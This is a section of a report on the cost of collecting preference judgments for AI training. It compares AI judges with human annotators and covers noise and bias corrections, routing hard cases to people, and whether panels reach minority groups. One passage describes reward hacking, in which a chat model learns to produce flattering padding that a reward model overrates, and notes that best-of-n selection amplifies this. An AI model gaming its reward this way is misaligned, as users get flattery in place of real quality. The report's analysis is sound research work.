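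Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used AI feedback on a much larger scale in *UltraFeedback*. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores, over a million in total, yielded 340,025 comparison pairs, nearly three times as many as the largest human-labeled dataset in their comparison.

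GPT-4 scored all four answers to a prompt together, so each round of scoring could produce up to six pairs. Judging six pairs separately in both orders would take 12 requests. If each prompt took four requests, one per criterion, with 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per request, the scores would have cost about $20,000 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, or six cents per pair. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a common price today, they would cost about $1,800, or half a cent per pair.

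Scoring four criteria separately helped only a little. A reward model trained partly on the separate scores predicted human verdicts correctly 71.0 per cent of the time, compared with 69.9 per cent when Cui and colleagues replaced them with one overall score per answer. A developer on a small budget could ask for only the overall score and spend the savings on more prompts.

### Current prices

A prompt and two answers in UltraFeedback average about 800 tokens. The table assumes two runs per judgment and 1,500 input tokens, which leaves about 700 for instructions. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list.

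| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | 300 tokens out per run | 3,000 tokens out per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0006 | $0.0033 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.012 | $0.066 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.024 | $0.132 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.048 | $0.264 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.060 | $0.330 |

A million AI judgments would cost between $600 and $330,000. At a dollar each, a million human judgments would cost $1 million, so AI feedback may be anywhere from three to more than 1,600 times cheaper.

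Lambert says AI feedback from a frontier model costs less than a cent in 2026, but his example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced with much stronger models. His figure is reasonable for a small model, or for a mid-priced one at a discount. It is much too low for GPT-6 Astra, which costs six cents per judgment even when it writes short explanations.

Most developers can get a discount by submitting requests in batches, because they rarely need a preference judgment within seconds. Anthropic halves its prices for batched requests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same discount for that model. Anthropic's discount reduces the cost of a short Sonnet 5.5 judgment from 1.2 cents to 0.6 cents.

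Caching saves money when many judgments share the same long instructions. The provider stores the instructions after the first request and charges much less to read them again. Without caching, adding 5,000 tokens of guidelines to a short Sonnet 5.5 judgment would raise its cost from 1.2 cents to 3.2 cents. With caching, the judgment costs about 1.3 cents, because Anthropic charges a twentieth of this model's normal input price for stored text. Long guidelines therefore add little to the cost of an AI judgment, whereas a developer would have to pay a human annotator for the time spent studying them.

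The cheapest models may not be worth using if their judgments are much worse. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with human preferences on 63 per cent of summary pairs and the largest on 78 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Today's small models are far more capable than those of 2023, but developers should still test one on their own prompts before buying a million judgments.

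### Why cheaper tokens need not mean cheaper judgments

Sonnet 5.5's input tokens cost a fifteenth of what GPT-4's did in 2023, and its output tokens cost a sixth. With the same number of tokens, Lee's judgment would now cost less than half a cent instead of 5.7 cents. But if the model wrote 3,000 tokens per run instead of 61, the judgment would cost 6.3 cents. It would cost the same as in 2023 at about 2,700 output tokens per run.

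Many current models produce long reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it as output. GPT-6 Astra has five settings for reasoning effort, from low to max, so the same comparison can cost very different amounts on the same model. Caching and shorter prompts save little when the reasoning is long, because they lower only input costs. When Sonnet 5.5 writes 3,000 tokens per run, output accounts for 91 per cent of the bill.

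More reasoning doesn't always improve the verdict enough to justify the cost. In Lee's experiment, asking a model with detailed instructions to explain its judgment raised its agreement with people on summaries from 77.4 to 78.0 per cent. Generating 16 explanations for each order of a comparison and averaging the results took 32 runs instead of two, and agreement fell to between 72.8 and 76.2 per cent. These explanations were generated with more randomness, which may have made them worse. Lambert cites other research in which repeated sampling improved judgments, so a developer should test it on a few hundred examples first.

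Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a synthetic pair at one to two cents, including 32 votes, so each vote costs at most about 0.06 cents. Using Sonnet 5.5 for the 32 votes would cost 19 cents at 300 output tokens per vote.

Longer prompts can also raise the price per token. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and the higher price applies to the whole request, so reading 100,000 tokens twice costs two cents but reading 120,000 tokens twice costs 12 cents. A developer comparing long reports with their source files could easily cross that threshold. Token counts may not be comparable between models, because with Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic changed how it divides text into tokens.

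Developers may also use more judgments as the price falls. Lee and colleagues tested a method with no reward model, in which a language model scored every new answer during training. For summarisation, training went through about 117,000 posts eight times. With one summary per post each time, that makes about 935,000 scores. Judging the 92,000 pairs in the human dataset in both orders would take 184,000 runs. The extra scores improved the summaries, which people preferred 60 per cent of the time to those from a model trained in the usual way with the same small judge.

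### Costs outside the formula

The formula covers only the judging, not the production of the answers, which is a larger share of the total cost than it is with human judges. Two 300-token answers from Sonnet 5.5 cost about 0.7 cents, more than half the cost of a short judgment. A developer training its own model would pay for computing time instead.

Lee and colleagues' six-cent figure leaves out the staff time needed to write good instructions. They tested 11 prompts on the summaries. The AI's judgments matched people's 78.0 per cent of the time with the best prompt and 76.1 per cent with the simplest. That small difference may have mattered, because people preferred the model trained with the better prompt 59 per cent of the time, or 55 per cent after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues caution that they compared only two models.

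Some developers use a rubric, a separate list of criteria for each prompt. In Lambert's example, about a museum exhibit, the answer must name exactly five artifacts from different cultures. Another model usually writes the rubric. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, writing a rubric with 1,000 input tokens and 700 output tokens costs 0.9 cents per prompt, and the judge then has to read the rubric in every run.

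The developer also needs some human judgments to check whether the model's verdicts are any good. Lee and colleagues could use free, existing human judgments, 3,000 to 4,000 for each task. For a new task, 3,000 judgments at a dollar each would cost $3,000. In the following example, the $10,000 for staff is an invented figure:

| Expense | 10,000 AI judgments | 500,000 AI judgments |
|---|---|---|
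| Model calls at 1.2 cents | $120 | $6,000 |
| Human judgments for checking | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Staff time to design and test prompts | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $13,120 | $19,000 |
| Full cost per AI judgment | $1.31 | $0.038 |

For a small dataset, AI feedback may therefore cost as much per judgment as ordinary crowdwork, although staff time would add to the price of crowdwork too. AI feedback has a big advantage at larger scale, where the next 490,000 judgments cost only $5,880.

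Licence terms can also affect the price. A provider may prohibit customers from using its model's outputs, including verdicts, to train a competing model. A developer training such a model would need special permission or a different judge, such as a model it can download and run under a licence that allows this use. If it ran a downloaded model, it would pay for hardware and engineers instead of tokens, so the prices in the table wouldn't apply.

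### Adding a language or a persona

A developer who wants the opinion of a retired farmer in Kerala normally has to find one. With AI feedback, the developer can instead use a simulated persona, adding a description of the farmer to the instructions and asking the model to judge as that person would. A 100-token description adds 0.04 cents to each judgment on Sonnet 5.5, or $400 per million judgments.

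Asking several personas about the same answers costs more, because each needs its own judgment, but the total is still small. If 1,000 personas each made 27 comparisons, about as many as a PRISM participant, the model calls would cost about $335. At the rates Prolific charges companies, sessions with 1,000 real people would cost about $20,000. The personas would also be available immediately, including those representing people from countries where Prolific has hardly any members.

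Adding a language is similarly cheap, provided the model knows it well. Even if a text takes twice as many tokens in that language as in English, a short judgment costs only 1.8 cents instead of 1.2. The developer doesn't have to recruit annotators or find auditors who can read their explanations, both of which were obstacles for Community Alignment.

AI judges can give varied verdicts without personas. Dubois and colleagues created 13 simulated annotators by varying the model and the prompt's format and examples. For training, they also reversed a quarter of the verdicts at random. This made the judgments about as inconsistent as those of real crowdworkers, but none of the 13 annotators represented a particular group of people.

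A developer can also include many people at low cost by asking them to help choose the principles behind AI feedback. Lambert mentions that Anthropic has trained models on principles that groups outside the company wrote. If a developer paid 1,000 people $20 each to discuss and vote on principles, it would spend $20,000 once, which comes to two cents per judgment over a million AI judgments.

Checking a simulated farmer's choices against those of real farmers costs more than the simulation. For 50 groups with 10,000 judgments each, the model calls would cost about $6,200. Buying just 300 human judgments from each group would cost $15,000 at a dollar each, and more for groups that are hard to find. In some countries, the developer might not find enough people at all, as with PLURAL's models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

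## Correcting the cost for noise and bias

A one-cent AI judgment is a bargain only if the developer can learn enough from it about what people prefer. Judgments can be misleading because of noise or bias. Noise is random error, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong answer, and it averages out as the developer buys more judgments. Bias is consistent error in one direction, such as a judge favoring long answers, and buying more judgments from the same judge doesn't reduce it.

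### The noise discount

Suppose 60 per cent of a group prefer answer A to answer B, and each label records a person's preference correctly with probability p. The share of labels that favour A is then:

observed share = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × true share

If labels are right 75 per cent of the time, A appears to win 55 per cent of the votes instead of 60. This halves its lead over an even split, from ten points to five, but the random variation between samples stays about the same. Detecting the smaller lead as reliably therefore takes about four times as many labels. In general, the information in a label is roughly proportional to (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the label is right. This approximation is most accurate when opinion is nearly evenly split.

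| Chance that a label is right | (2p − 1)² | Labels needed to match one perfect label | Price that equals $1 for a 75% label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 25 | $0.16 |
| 65% | 0.09 | 11.1 | $0.36 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 | $1.00 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 2.0 | $1.96 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 1.2 | $3.24 |

One label at 75 per cent accuracy is worth about 2.8 labels at 65 per cent. If a vendor charges 50 cents for the less accurate label, matching one of the better labels costs about $1.40, which is more than a vendor charging a dollar for the better label.

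The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun describes a way to build this into a reward model. Each annotator gets a reliability number, which multiplies the gap between two answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. With a one-point gap, an annotator with a reliability of 1 picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time, and one with 0.5 picks it 62 per cent. On close pairs, halving the reliability cuts the information in a judgment to a quarter, as in the table. The survey notes that the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not others, so one number per annotator is only a rough guide.

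A developer rarely knows p but can estimate it from how often annotators agree. If two annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate, (2p − 1)² equals 2a − 1, where a is their agreement rate. GDPval's professionals agreed 71 per cent of the time, which gives a (2p − 1)² of 0.42 and an accuracy of about 82 per cent, assuming that every disagreement came from a mistake.

A developer worried only about noise is usually better off buying judgments on new pairs than having several people judge each pair, since model calls are cheap. If three annotators who are each right 75 per cent of the time vote on one pair, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time, and the verdict carries 0.47 units of information. Three single labels on three different pairs carry 0.75 units in total.

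### Disagreement that isn't error

Estimating accuracy from agreement fails when people want different things. If 60 per cent of a group prefer A and everyone reports their preference perfectly, two people chosen at random agree 52 per cent of the time. The calculation then gives the labels an accuracy of 60 per cent, although nobody made a mistake and paying for more careful annotators wouldn't raise that figure.

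One way to separate noise from real disagreement is to show people some of the same pairs again a week later. If someone repeats their verdict, they have a stable preference, even if most other people disagree with it, and if they reverse it, they are adding noise. The developer can then calculate the discount from how often each person repeats their verdicts.

In an example from *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment that criticised men who tell women what to do with their bodies. Both groups' average rating was 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the men all chose one of two neighbouring ratings, while two women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. Eight people are too few to show that men and women differ in general, but a developer who kept only the averages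 would miss the disagreement here, and one who removed outliers might discard the rating from the woman who was most offended.

Reliability scores carry a similar risk. If a reward model assumes that everyone shares the same preferences, a careful person with unusual values looks unreliable, and a developer who buys fewer judgments from "unreliable" people would filter out a minority. Liu, Shi and Sun argue that the developer must first decide whether to estimate an average preference, a subgroup's or an individual's.

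### How many people match a biased judge

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a group prefers A to B. The true figure is 50 per cent, but the AI judge puts it at 55. Running the judge 10,000 times makes the estimate more precise, but it will still be about 55 per cent.

A random sample of people has sampling error but no such bias. Near an even split, the typical error is the square root of 0.25 / n, where n is the number of people. That is 10 percentage points with 25 people, 5 with 100, and 2.5 with 400. A random sample of about 100 people is therefore as accurate as this AI judge. At a dollar per judgment, people are the better choice once the developer can spend more than about $100 on the question.

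The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the bias:

people needed to match the AI judge = 0.25 / bias²

It takes 25 people to match the accuracy of a source with a bias of ten points, and 625 to match one with a bias of two points. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) develops a similar idea for simulated survey answers. It defines a model's effective human sample size as the number of real respondents the model is worth, and this number does not grow as the model generates more answers.

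The developer doesn't know the AI judge's bias in advance, and detecting it takes more human judgments than getting an equally accurate estimate from people alone. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point bias at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the developer needs about 800 human judgments. Those judgments alone already give a better estimate than the AI judge does.

Real samples of people also have some bias. If a panel's members differ from the target group by three points, it takes about 156 of them to match the AI judge's five-point error. If they differ by five points, no number of them will do better than the judge, and the developer should spend money on finding a better panel rather than on a larger sample.

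### Why training a reward model is less simple

At $100 per question, a dataset with a million prompts would cost $100 million. A developer training a reward model can spend far less by buying a single human judgment for each prompt, because the model learns patterns across prompts and the errors partly average out over many similar ones.

An AI judge's errors can also average out if they go in different directions on different prompts, but not if the judge makes the same kind of mistake everywhere. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists two such biases besides position bias, one towards longer answers and one towards answers from models similar to the judge. If the judge favours longer answers across a million pairs, the reward model learns to favour them too.

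The effect of an error also depends on how close the vote is. A judge that underestimates support for A by five percentage points still picks the group's choice if 70 per cent of people prefer A, but reverses it if only 52 per cent do.

Training can then make a small bias much larger. The chat model learns to write whatever scores highly, so it tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose one answer in 100 contains flattering padding and the reward model scores such answers far too highly. This hardly affects the average error on a random sample of answers. But if the developer generates 100 answers and picks the highest-scoring one, there is a 63 per cent chance that it contains the padding.

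Liu, Shi and Sun warn that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee good results after training, when the chat model's answers have changed. One remedy they describe is to average the scores of several reward models, which makes it harder for the chat model to exploit any one model's quirks. This would help less if all the reward models learned from the same biased labels.

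### Whose preferences AI judges reproduce

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, against 43,402 ratings from 971 people. The people had rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were, on five-point scales. The researchers compared the distribution of each model's ratings with the distribution of each demographic group's ratings, rather than comparing averages. A similarity of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they are at opposite ends of the scale.

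When the models were given no description of a rater, their ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated people. For instruction-tuned models, which developers normally use as judges, the gap between white and Black annotators averaged 0.047. This is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings one step further from Black annotators' ratings. The models matched men and women about equally well. Schäfer and colleagues (2025), whom Occhipinti and colleagues cite, also found two proprietary models furthest from Black annotators.

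The researchers then told the models to answer as a person of a given gender, age, race or education, or a combination of two of these. For instruction-tuned models, this made almost no difference to similarity with real annotators on average, though similarity rose for some groups and fell for others. Telling a model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its similarity to real Black annotators by 0.033 overall and by 0.074 on offensiveness. Telling it to answer as a Black woman lowered similarity by 0.087 on offensiveness, the largest effect in the study.

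The personas mostly exaggerated or invented differences. On a scale of 0 to 100, Black annotators rated comments about 5 points more offensive than the average annotator did, but the Black persona raised the models' ratings by 8. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the female persona raised the models' ratings by about 4. Asian annotators rated emails slightly less polite than the average annotator did, but the Asian persona made the models rate them more polite.

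Larger models matched people better overall, but personas worked no better on them than on smaller models. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, improved with personas for every group, but without personas they matched people much less well than the instruction-tuned models did. The study didn't include the largest commercial models, so a developer using one should run its own test.

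All three tasks involved rating one English text at a time, so the results don't carry over directly to preference judgments. If a persona makes a model rate every text as more offensive by the same amount, the ratings are wrong, but the model still picks the less offensive of two answers. A persona may distort comparisons less than ratings. Still, the study gives a developer little reason to assume that a simulated farmer in Kerala will make the same choices as real farmers there.

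The GPT-4o judge in Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment research did better, but its task was easier because the researchers told it which value to look for. On 120 PRISM comparisons that they had labeled by hand, it was right 85.8 per cent of the time for secular-rational against traditional values, and 78.3 per cent for self-expression against survival values. With so few comparisons, each figure could easily be six or seven points off. On the model-written answers that the team had picked for its survey to express particular values, the judge's accuracy was 80 to 91 per cent across five languages.

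These figures show that a model can usually identify a traditional answer, but not that it can predict who would choose one. If 60 per cent of a group prefer traditional answers and the developer tells the judge only that the group is traditional, the judge will pick the traditional answer whenever it can identify it, and a modest majority will wrongly appear as near-unanimity. The developer still has to ask people in the group to learn that the figure is 60 per cent.

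### Sending the hard cases to people

If an AI judges most comparisons correctly, a developer can save money by paying people only for the rest. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds the cases the AI probably got wrong. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The system then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with their labels.

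At the top of the ranking, the reward model scores the preferred answer far above the rejected one, so the label is probably right. Near the bottom, the two scores are close or contradict the label, so people check those pairs. At the very bottom, the rejected answer scores so much higher that the system reverses the label without human review. The corrected labels and the most trustworthy ones go into the next round of training, and the process repeats.

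Xu and colleagues report matching the quality of full human annotation with 6 to 7 per cent of the human labels on two existing datasets, one of chat answers and one of summaries. At a dollar per label, the human labels for 100,000 pairs would cost $6,000 to $7,000 instead of $100,000. AI labels at 1.2 cents each would add $1,200, and the developer would also pay for computing time and staff. The total saving could still be about 90 per cent.

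This saving depends on the reward model disagreeing with the AI judge's wrong labels. If the two share a bias, they agree, and the biased labels go to the top of the ranking, where hardly anyone checks them. Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample from the top, but it is less than 0.1 per cent of the data, or under 100 pairs out of 100,000. Checking so few pairs would reveal a judge that was badly wrong about the task, but probably not a five-point bias.

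The method also treats each pair as having one correct human preference. Zhang and colleagues report that those preferences came from just 115 annotators in the chat dataset. If a label reflects a minority's preference and conflicts with the main pattern in the data, the system may treat it as an error and reverse it.

### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Instead of looking for individual mistakes, a developer can measure the AI judge's average error and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains the calculation, which in its simplest form is:

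corrected estimate = AI average on the large sample + (human average − AI average) on the small sample

Suppose an AI judge compares 10,000 pairs of answers and prefers the shorter answer in 40 per cent of them. People judge a random 500 pairs of the same kind and prefer the shorter answer in 52 per cent, while the AI prefers it in 41 per cent of those 500. The AI's figure for the 500 pairs is 11 points too low, so adding 11 points to the original 40 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 51 per cent. On average, this correction removes the bias completely, however poor the judge is.

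A poor judge still makes the corrected estimate less precise. If human verdicts are evenly split and the AI agrees with people less than 75 per cent of the time, the simple formula gives a noisier result than the 500 human judgments alone. Researchers therefore multiply the AI's contribution by a weight, which is lower for a less accurate judge. With the best weight and plenty of AI labels, the share of human judgments saved is about (2a − 1)², where a is the rate of agreement between the AI and people. The saving is 25 per cent at 75 per cent agreement and 64 per cent at 90 per cent agreement.

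Lee and colleagues' largest model agreed with people on 78 per cent of summary pairs. With a judge like that, a developer could replace 1,000 human judgments with about 710 human judgments and 10,700 AI judgments. The bill would fall only from $1,000 to about $840, even though a human judgment costs $1 and an AI judgment costs 1.2 cents.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a similarly modest gain on real comparisons. The researchers repeatedly drew 100 to 500 human-labeled comparisons and 1,000 or 2,000 others from a set of 5,360. The standard method was only slightly more accurate than using the human labels alone, because the AI's preferences were weakly related to people's. Another version did significantly better by first predicting where the AI would agree with people and relying on the AI mainly there.

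Routing only the hard cases to people makes correction difficult, because the AI's error on those cases will be much larger than its average error. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on correcting AI evaluations assumes the cases people judge are chosen without regard to earlier verdicts, although some newer methods relax this assumption. A developer can avoid the problem by also sending people a random 2 per cent of the easy cases and counting each one 50 times when calculating the average error.

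A small human sample can also improve individual AI labels. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) used a few human annotations to adjust AI judges' ratings, and the adjusted ratings were more accurate on every dataset tested. Even logistic regression, a standard statistical method that costs almost nothing to run, beat the raw ratings. Showing the judge human-labeled examples in its prompt worked poorly by comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* nevertheless used that approach, giving its AI judges up to eight examples and much the same guidelines as its human annotators received.

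Xia and colleagues apply the correction to training itself. Direct preference optimisation trains a chat model by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when the model favours rejected answers. On the pairs that people have judged, the researchers calculate the loss twice, once with the AI's verdicts and once with the people's. They subtract the difference, which measures how far the AI's verdicts distort training, from the loss on the AI-labelled data. If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, they also reweight those pairs.

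To test this, they took existing human-labeled datasets, reversed 40 per cent of the labels at random to imitate a bad AI judge, and restored the true labels for 20 per cent of the pairs. GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers:

| Training data and method | Wins, chat answers | Wins, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 44.0% | 47.8% |
| True and faulty labels mixed together | 55.3% | 65.0% |
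| The same labels with the correction | 67.1% | 78.8% |
| All true labels | 68.0% | 80.4% |

The corrected chat model recovered 92 per cent of the loss caused by the faulty labels. If human labels cost a dollar each and AI labels 1.2 cents, the corrected dataset would cost about a fifth as much as one with only human labels.

But reversing labels at random creates noise, not the kind of bias that real AI judges have. In a more realistic test, which still involved no humans, a small language model supplied the faulty labels and a larger one stood in for people. The correction recovered only about 60 per cent of the loss. The gap between the two results is a reason to expect less than a fourfold or fivefold saving with a real judge.

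*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses patterns in a model's internal activity to spread a small set of labels across a larger dataset. In a small human evaluation, the resulting model beat one trained on 50,000 original labels, 100 times as many as in the small set, when the training used a method related to direct preference optimisation. With direct preference optimisation itself, the model trained on the 50,000 original labels won, so the saving depends on the training method as well as the labels.

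### Whether the savings hold for minorities

A correction that removes the average error across a population can still leave a large error for a group within it. Suppose an AI judge estimates that 70 per cent of people prefer answer A. The true figure is 72 per cent for the majority and 52 per cent for a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. The overall figure is therefore 70 per cent, so the average error is zero and the correction changes nothing, but a developer who relied on the estimate would be wrong about the minority by 18 points.

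Average accuracy can hide the same problem in training data. If a tenth of users disagree with everyone else on a fifth of all pairs, those disagreements make up 2 per cent of verdicts. A reward model that always predicted the majority's preference would match the other 98 per cent and be wrong every time the minority wanted something different. Neither Xu's target of matching a dataset's human labels nor Xia's win rates would reveal this, because both use a single standard for everyone.

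The developer needs human judgments from a particular group to correct the AI's error for that group. A random sample of 500 people would include about 50 from a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and their average would typically be off by seven points. Fifty people are enough to detect an 18-point error but not to correct it precisely.

AI labels also replace the fewest human judgments for the groups the AI judge agrees with least. If the judge matches the majority's verdicts 85 per cent of the time, the developer needs about 51 human judgments to get the precision of 100 human judgments without AI labels. If it matches the minority's verdicts only 65 per cent of the time, the developer needs 91, all from members of the minority.

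## Working out which populations a budget reaches

A developer that wants to know what a group prefers needs judgments from the group's members. Whether it can get them depends on the price of each judgment, how many people it has to ask, and whether anyone can recruit them.

| Source | One judgment | Cost | What the cost covers | Year and status | One million judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
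| Crowdworkers from a vendor | A choice between answers | $1 or more | The vendor's bill | 2026, Lambert's estimate | $1 million or more |
| A vendor's balanced sample (Community Alignment) | The best of four answers | $0.93–$7.50 | Annotators' time, perhaps with the vendor's share | 2026, published hourly rates and assumed times | $930,000–$7.5 million |
| Domain experts | A choice between two answers, taking 15 minutes | about $38 | Pay and the vendor's share | 2026, illustration based on advertised pay | $38 million |
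| Census-quota panel (PRISM) | A comparison of two rated answers | $0.73 | Pay and the platform's fee | 2023 pay with current fees, calculated | $730,000 |
| AI feedback | A choice between two answers, run in both orders | $0.012 | Model calls for judging | Autumn 2026, calculated from list prices | $12,000 |

None of these figures includes the developer's own staff or the judgments it throws away.

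The panel looks cheaper than the vendor partly because PRISM's task was easy, and a vendor might charge about the same for similar work. So the gap between those two rows is less reliable than the gaps between ordinary people, experts and AI.

### How many people a group needs

It is still an open question how many people it takes to represent a population, according to Lambert. Statistics can answer a simple version of it. If a developer wants to know what share of a group prefers answer A to answer B, it needs:

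people needed = 1.96² × 0.25 / margin²

For a margin of five percentage points, this gives 385 people. The 1.96 means that the estimate will fall within five points of the true value in about 95 of 100 samples, and the 0.25 assumes an even split, which requires the largest sample. The size of the population hardly matters, so a survey of India needs about as many people as a survey of Iceland. But the formula assumes a random sample, and survey panels are made up of volunteers rather than randomly chosen people.

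If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, a proportional sample needs 7,700 people to include 385 from that group. With a quota, the developer asks about 7,700 people a few screening questions and gives the full task only to the 385 who qualify. The table assumes $20 for a session like PRISM's and 29 cents to screen one person.

| Group's share of the population | People sampled or screened | Cost of a proportional sample | Cost of a quota of 385 with screening |
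|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,925 | $38,500 | $8,250 |
| 5% | 7,700 | $154,000 | $9,900 |
| 1% | 38,500 | $770,000 | $18,700 |

The proportional sample also measures everyone else, so the extra money isn't wasted. But a developer who wants to hear only from the 5 per cent group would pay nearly 16 times as much as necessary. For the 1 per cent group, the bigger problem may be finding 38,500 people to screen, since only 36,205 Americans on Prolific were eligible for PRISM in 2023.

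The required sample grows quickly when a developer combines traits. Three age bands and two sexes in each of 20 countries make 120 cells, which need 46,200 people at 385 per cell. Prolific now allows up to 120 quota cells, up from 75 (Sinha, 2025, *Prolific in 2025*).

Even a large project can have too few people once it divides them into narrow groups. For HUMAINE, Prolific's leaderboard ranking chat models by people's preferences, researchers recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026). They sampled from 22 groups, counting each country's age bands, ethnic groups and political affiliations separately. Combining the three traits, so that young Black Labour voters form one group, would make 96 groups and require 36,960 people.

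HUMAINE's votes also have to cover many pairs of models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses votes on 15 of the models, which make 105 pairs. One ethnic group cast 14,266 votes, or about 136 per pair, while another cast 1,392, or about 13 per pair. With 13 votes the margin of error is 27 points, so a model the group prefers 60 to 40 could easily appear to lose.

Small samples can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. When Kirk and colleagues let groups of PRISM participants choose a model for everyone, groups of 10, 20 or 50 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose one that suited the wider population less well. Even with a large sample, a developer can't find a model that everyone likes. When American participants saw the most popular model beside three others, they chose it only 45 per cent of the time.

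Sampling small groups heavily also makes the overall result less precise. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans through YouGov in late 2025. To get results from each state, it aimed for about 1,000 people in most states regardless of population, then weighted the answers so that people in small states didn't count for too much. The national margin of error was 0.6 points, compared with 0.43 for a random sample of the same size, so the survey was about as precise as a random sample of 27,000, just over half its actual size.

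### Repeated judgments from the same person

PRISM's participants judged about 19 sets of answers each, and Community Alignment's annotators about 65. Nineteen judgments from one person reveal less about a group than one judgment from each of 19 people, because someone who likes short answers in the first conversation probably still likes them in the sixth. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which repetition inflates the sample size needed:

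design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per person, and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. If one verdict says nothing about the next, ρ is 0. If a person always favours the same kind of answer, ρ is 1. Dividing m by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments that one person's work is worth:

| Assumed ρ | 19 judgments | 65 judgments | Most that one person can be worth |
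|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 15.5 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

When ρ is 0.1, going from 19 to 65 judgments more than triples the work but adds only the equivalent of two independent judgments. ρ depends on the question. It is probably low for whether people prefer longer explanations of code, and high for whether they like answers that mention God. A developer can estimate ρ from any dataset that records who made each judgment, including PRISM and Community Alignment.

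Asking each person only once is usually wasteful too, because the developer pays for screening, training or a background survey however little each person then does. The cheapest compromise is:

best number per person = √((cost per person / cost per judgment) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

The cost per person is what the developer pays once for each participant. At company rates, a 15-minute survey like PRISM's costs about $4.30, and each comparison after it costs about 57 cents. With a ρ of 0.1, the best number of comparisons per person is √(4.30 / 0.57 × 9), or about eight. If the developer also has to screen 100 people to find each participant, the cost per person rises to about $33 and the best number of comparisons to 23.

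Community Alignment's annotators each held ten practice conversations, about as much work as 26 comparisons. The best number of comparisons per annotator would therefore be √(26 × 9), or about 15. Collecting 65 from each costs about 58 per cent more for the same precision. Collecting 30 would cost only 11 per cent more, so a developer doesn't have to hit the best number exactly.

The formula is for estimating a group's average preference. A developer who wants a model to adapt to individual users needs many judgments from each person. Zhang and colleagues collected many conversations per annotator with research on this kind of adaptation in mind.

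### Whether the panels have enough people

At PRISM's rate, a million interactions would take more than 51,000 people. Prolific's *Get authentic data for your research in hours, not weeks* advertises over 300,000 active participants, so the developer would need about one in six of them. Sinha reports that participants spent more than 8 million hours on studies and tasks in 2025. A million interactions would take about 60,000 hours, so the participants have enough time between them.

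Location limits which populations Prolific can reach. Its help page lists 37 countries, most of them rich. South Africa is the only African country on the list, and India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria are missing. The list may be out of date, since PLURAL had some participants in India, and Sinha mentions new participants from the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East and North Africa.

The numbers of people eligible for PRISM in 2023 show how quickly a country can run out. The table divides each pool into groups of 385, first assuming that everyone takes part and then that one person in five does:

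| Country | Eligible people | Groups if everyone takes part | Groups if a fifth take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36,205 | 94 | 18 |
| United Kingdom | 33,678 | 87 | 17 |
| South Africa | 6,584 | 17 | 3 |
| Mexico | 1,943 | 5 | 1 |
| Chile | 416 | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 272 | 0 | 0 |

A study without PRISM's rules on language and birthplace could reach more people. But with one person in five taking part, a developer could compare men and women in South Africa but not in Mexico, even if it offered people in both countries the same pay.

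YouGov's panel is far larger. Its *Most panels cut corners. Ours reflects reality* claims more than 30 million registered members in over 55 markets, but it gives no figures by country, and some members may be inactive. The panel can run short even in the United States. For Anthropic's survey, YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in Alaska and got 232. In Wyoming, the margin of error was 9.1 percentage points, the same as for a random sample of 116 people.

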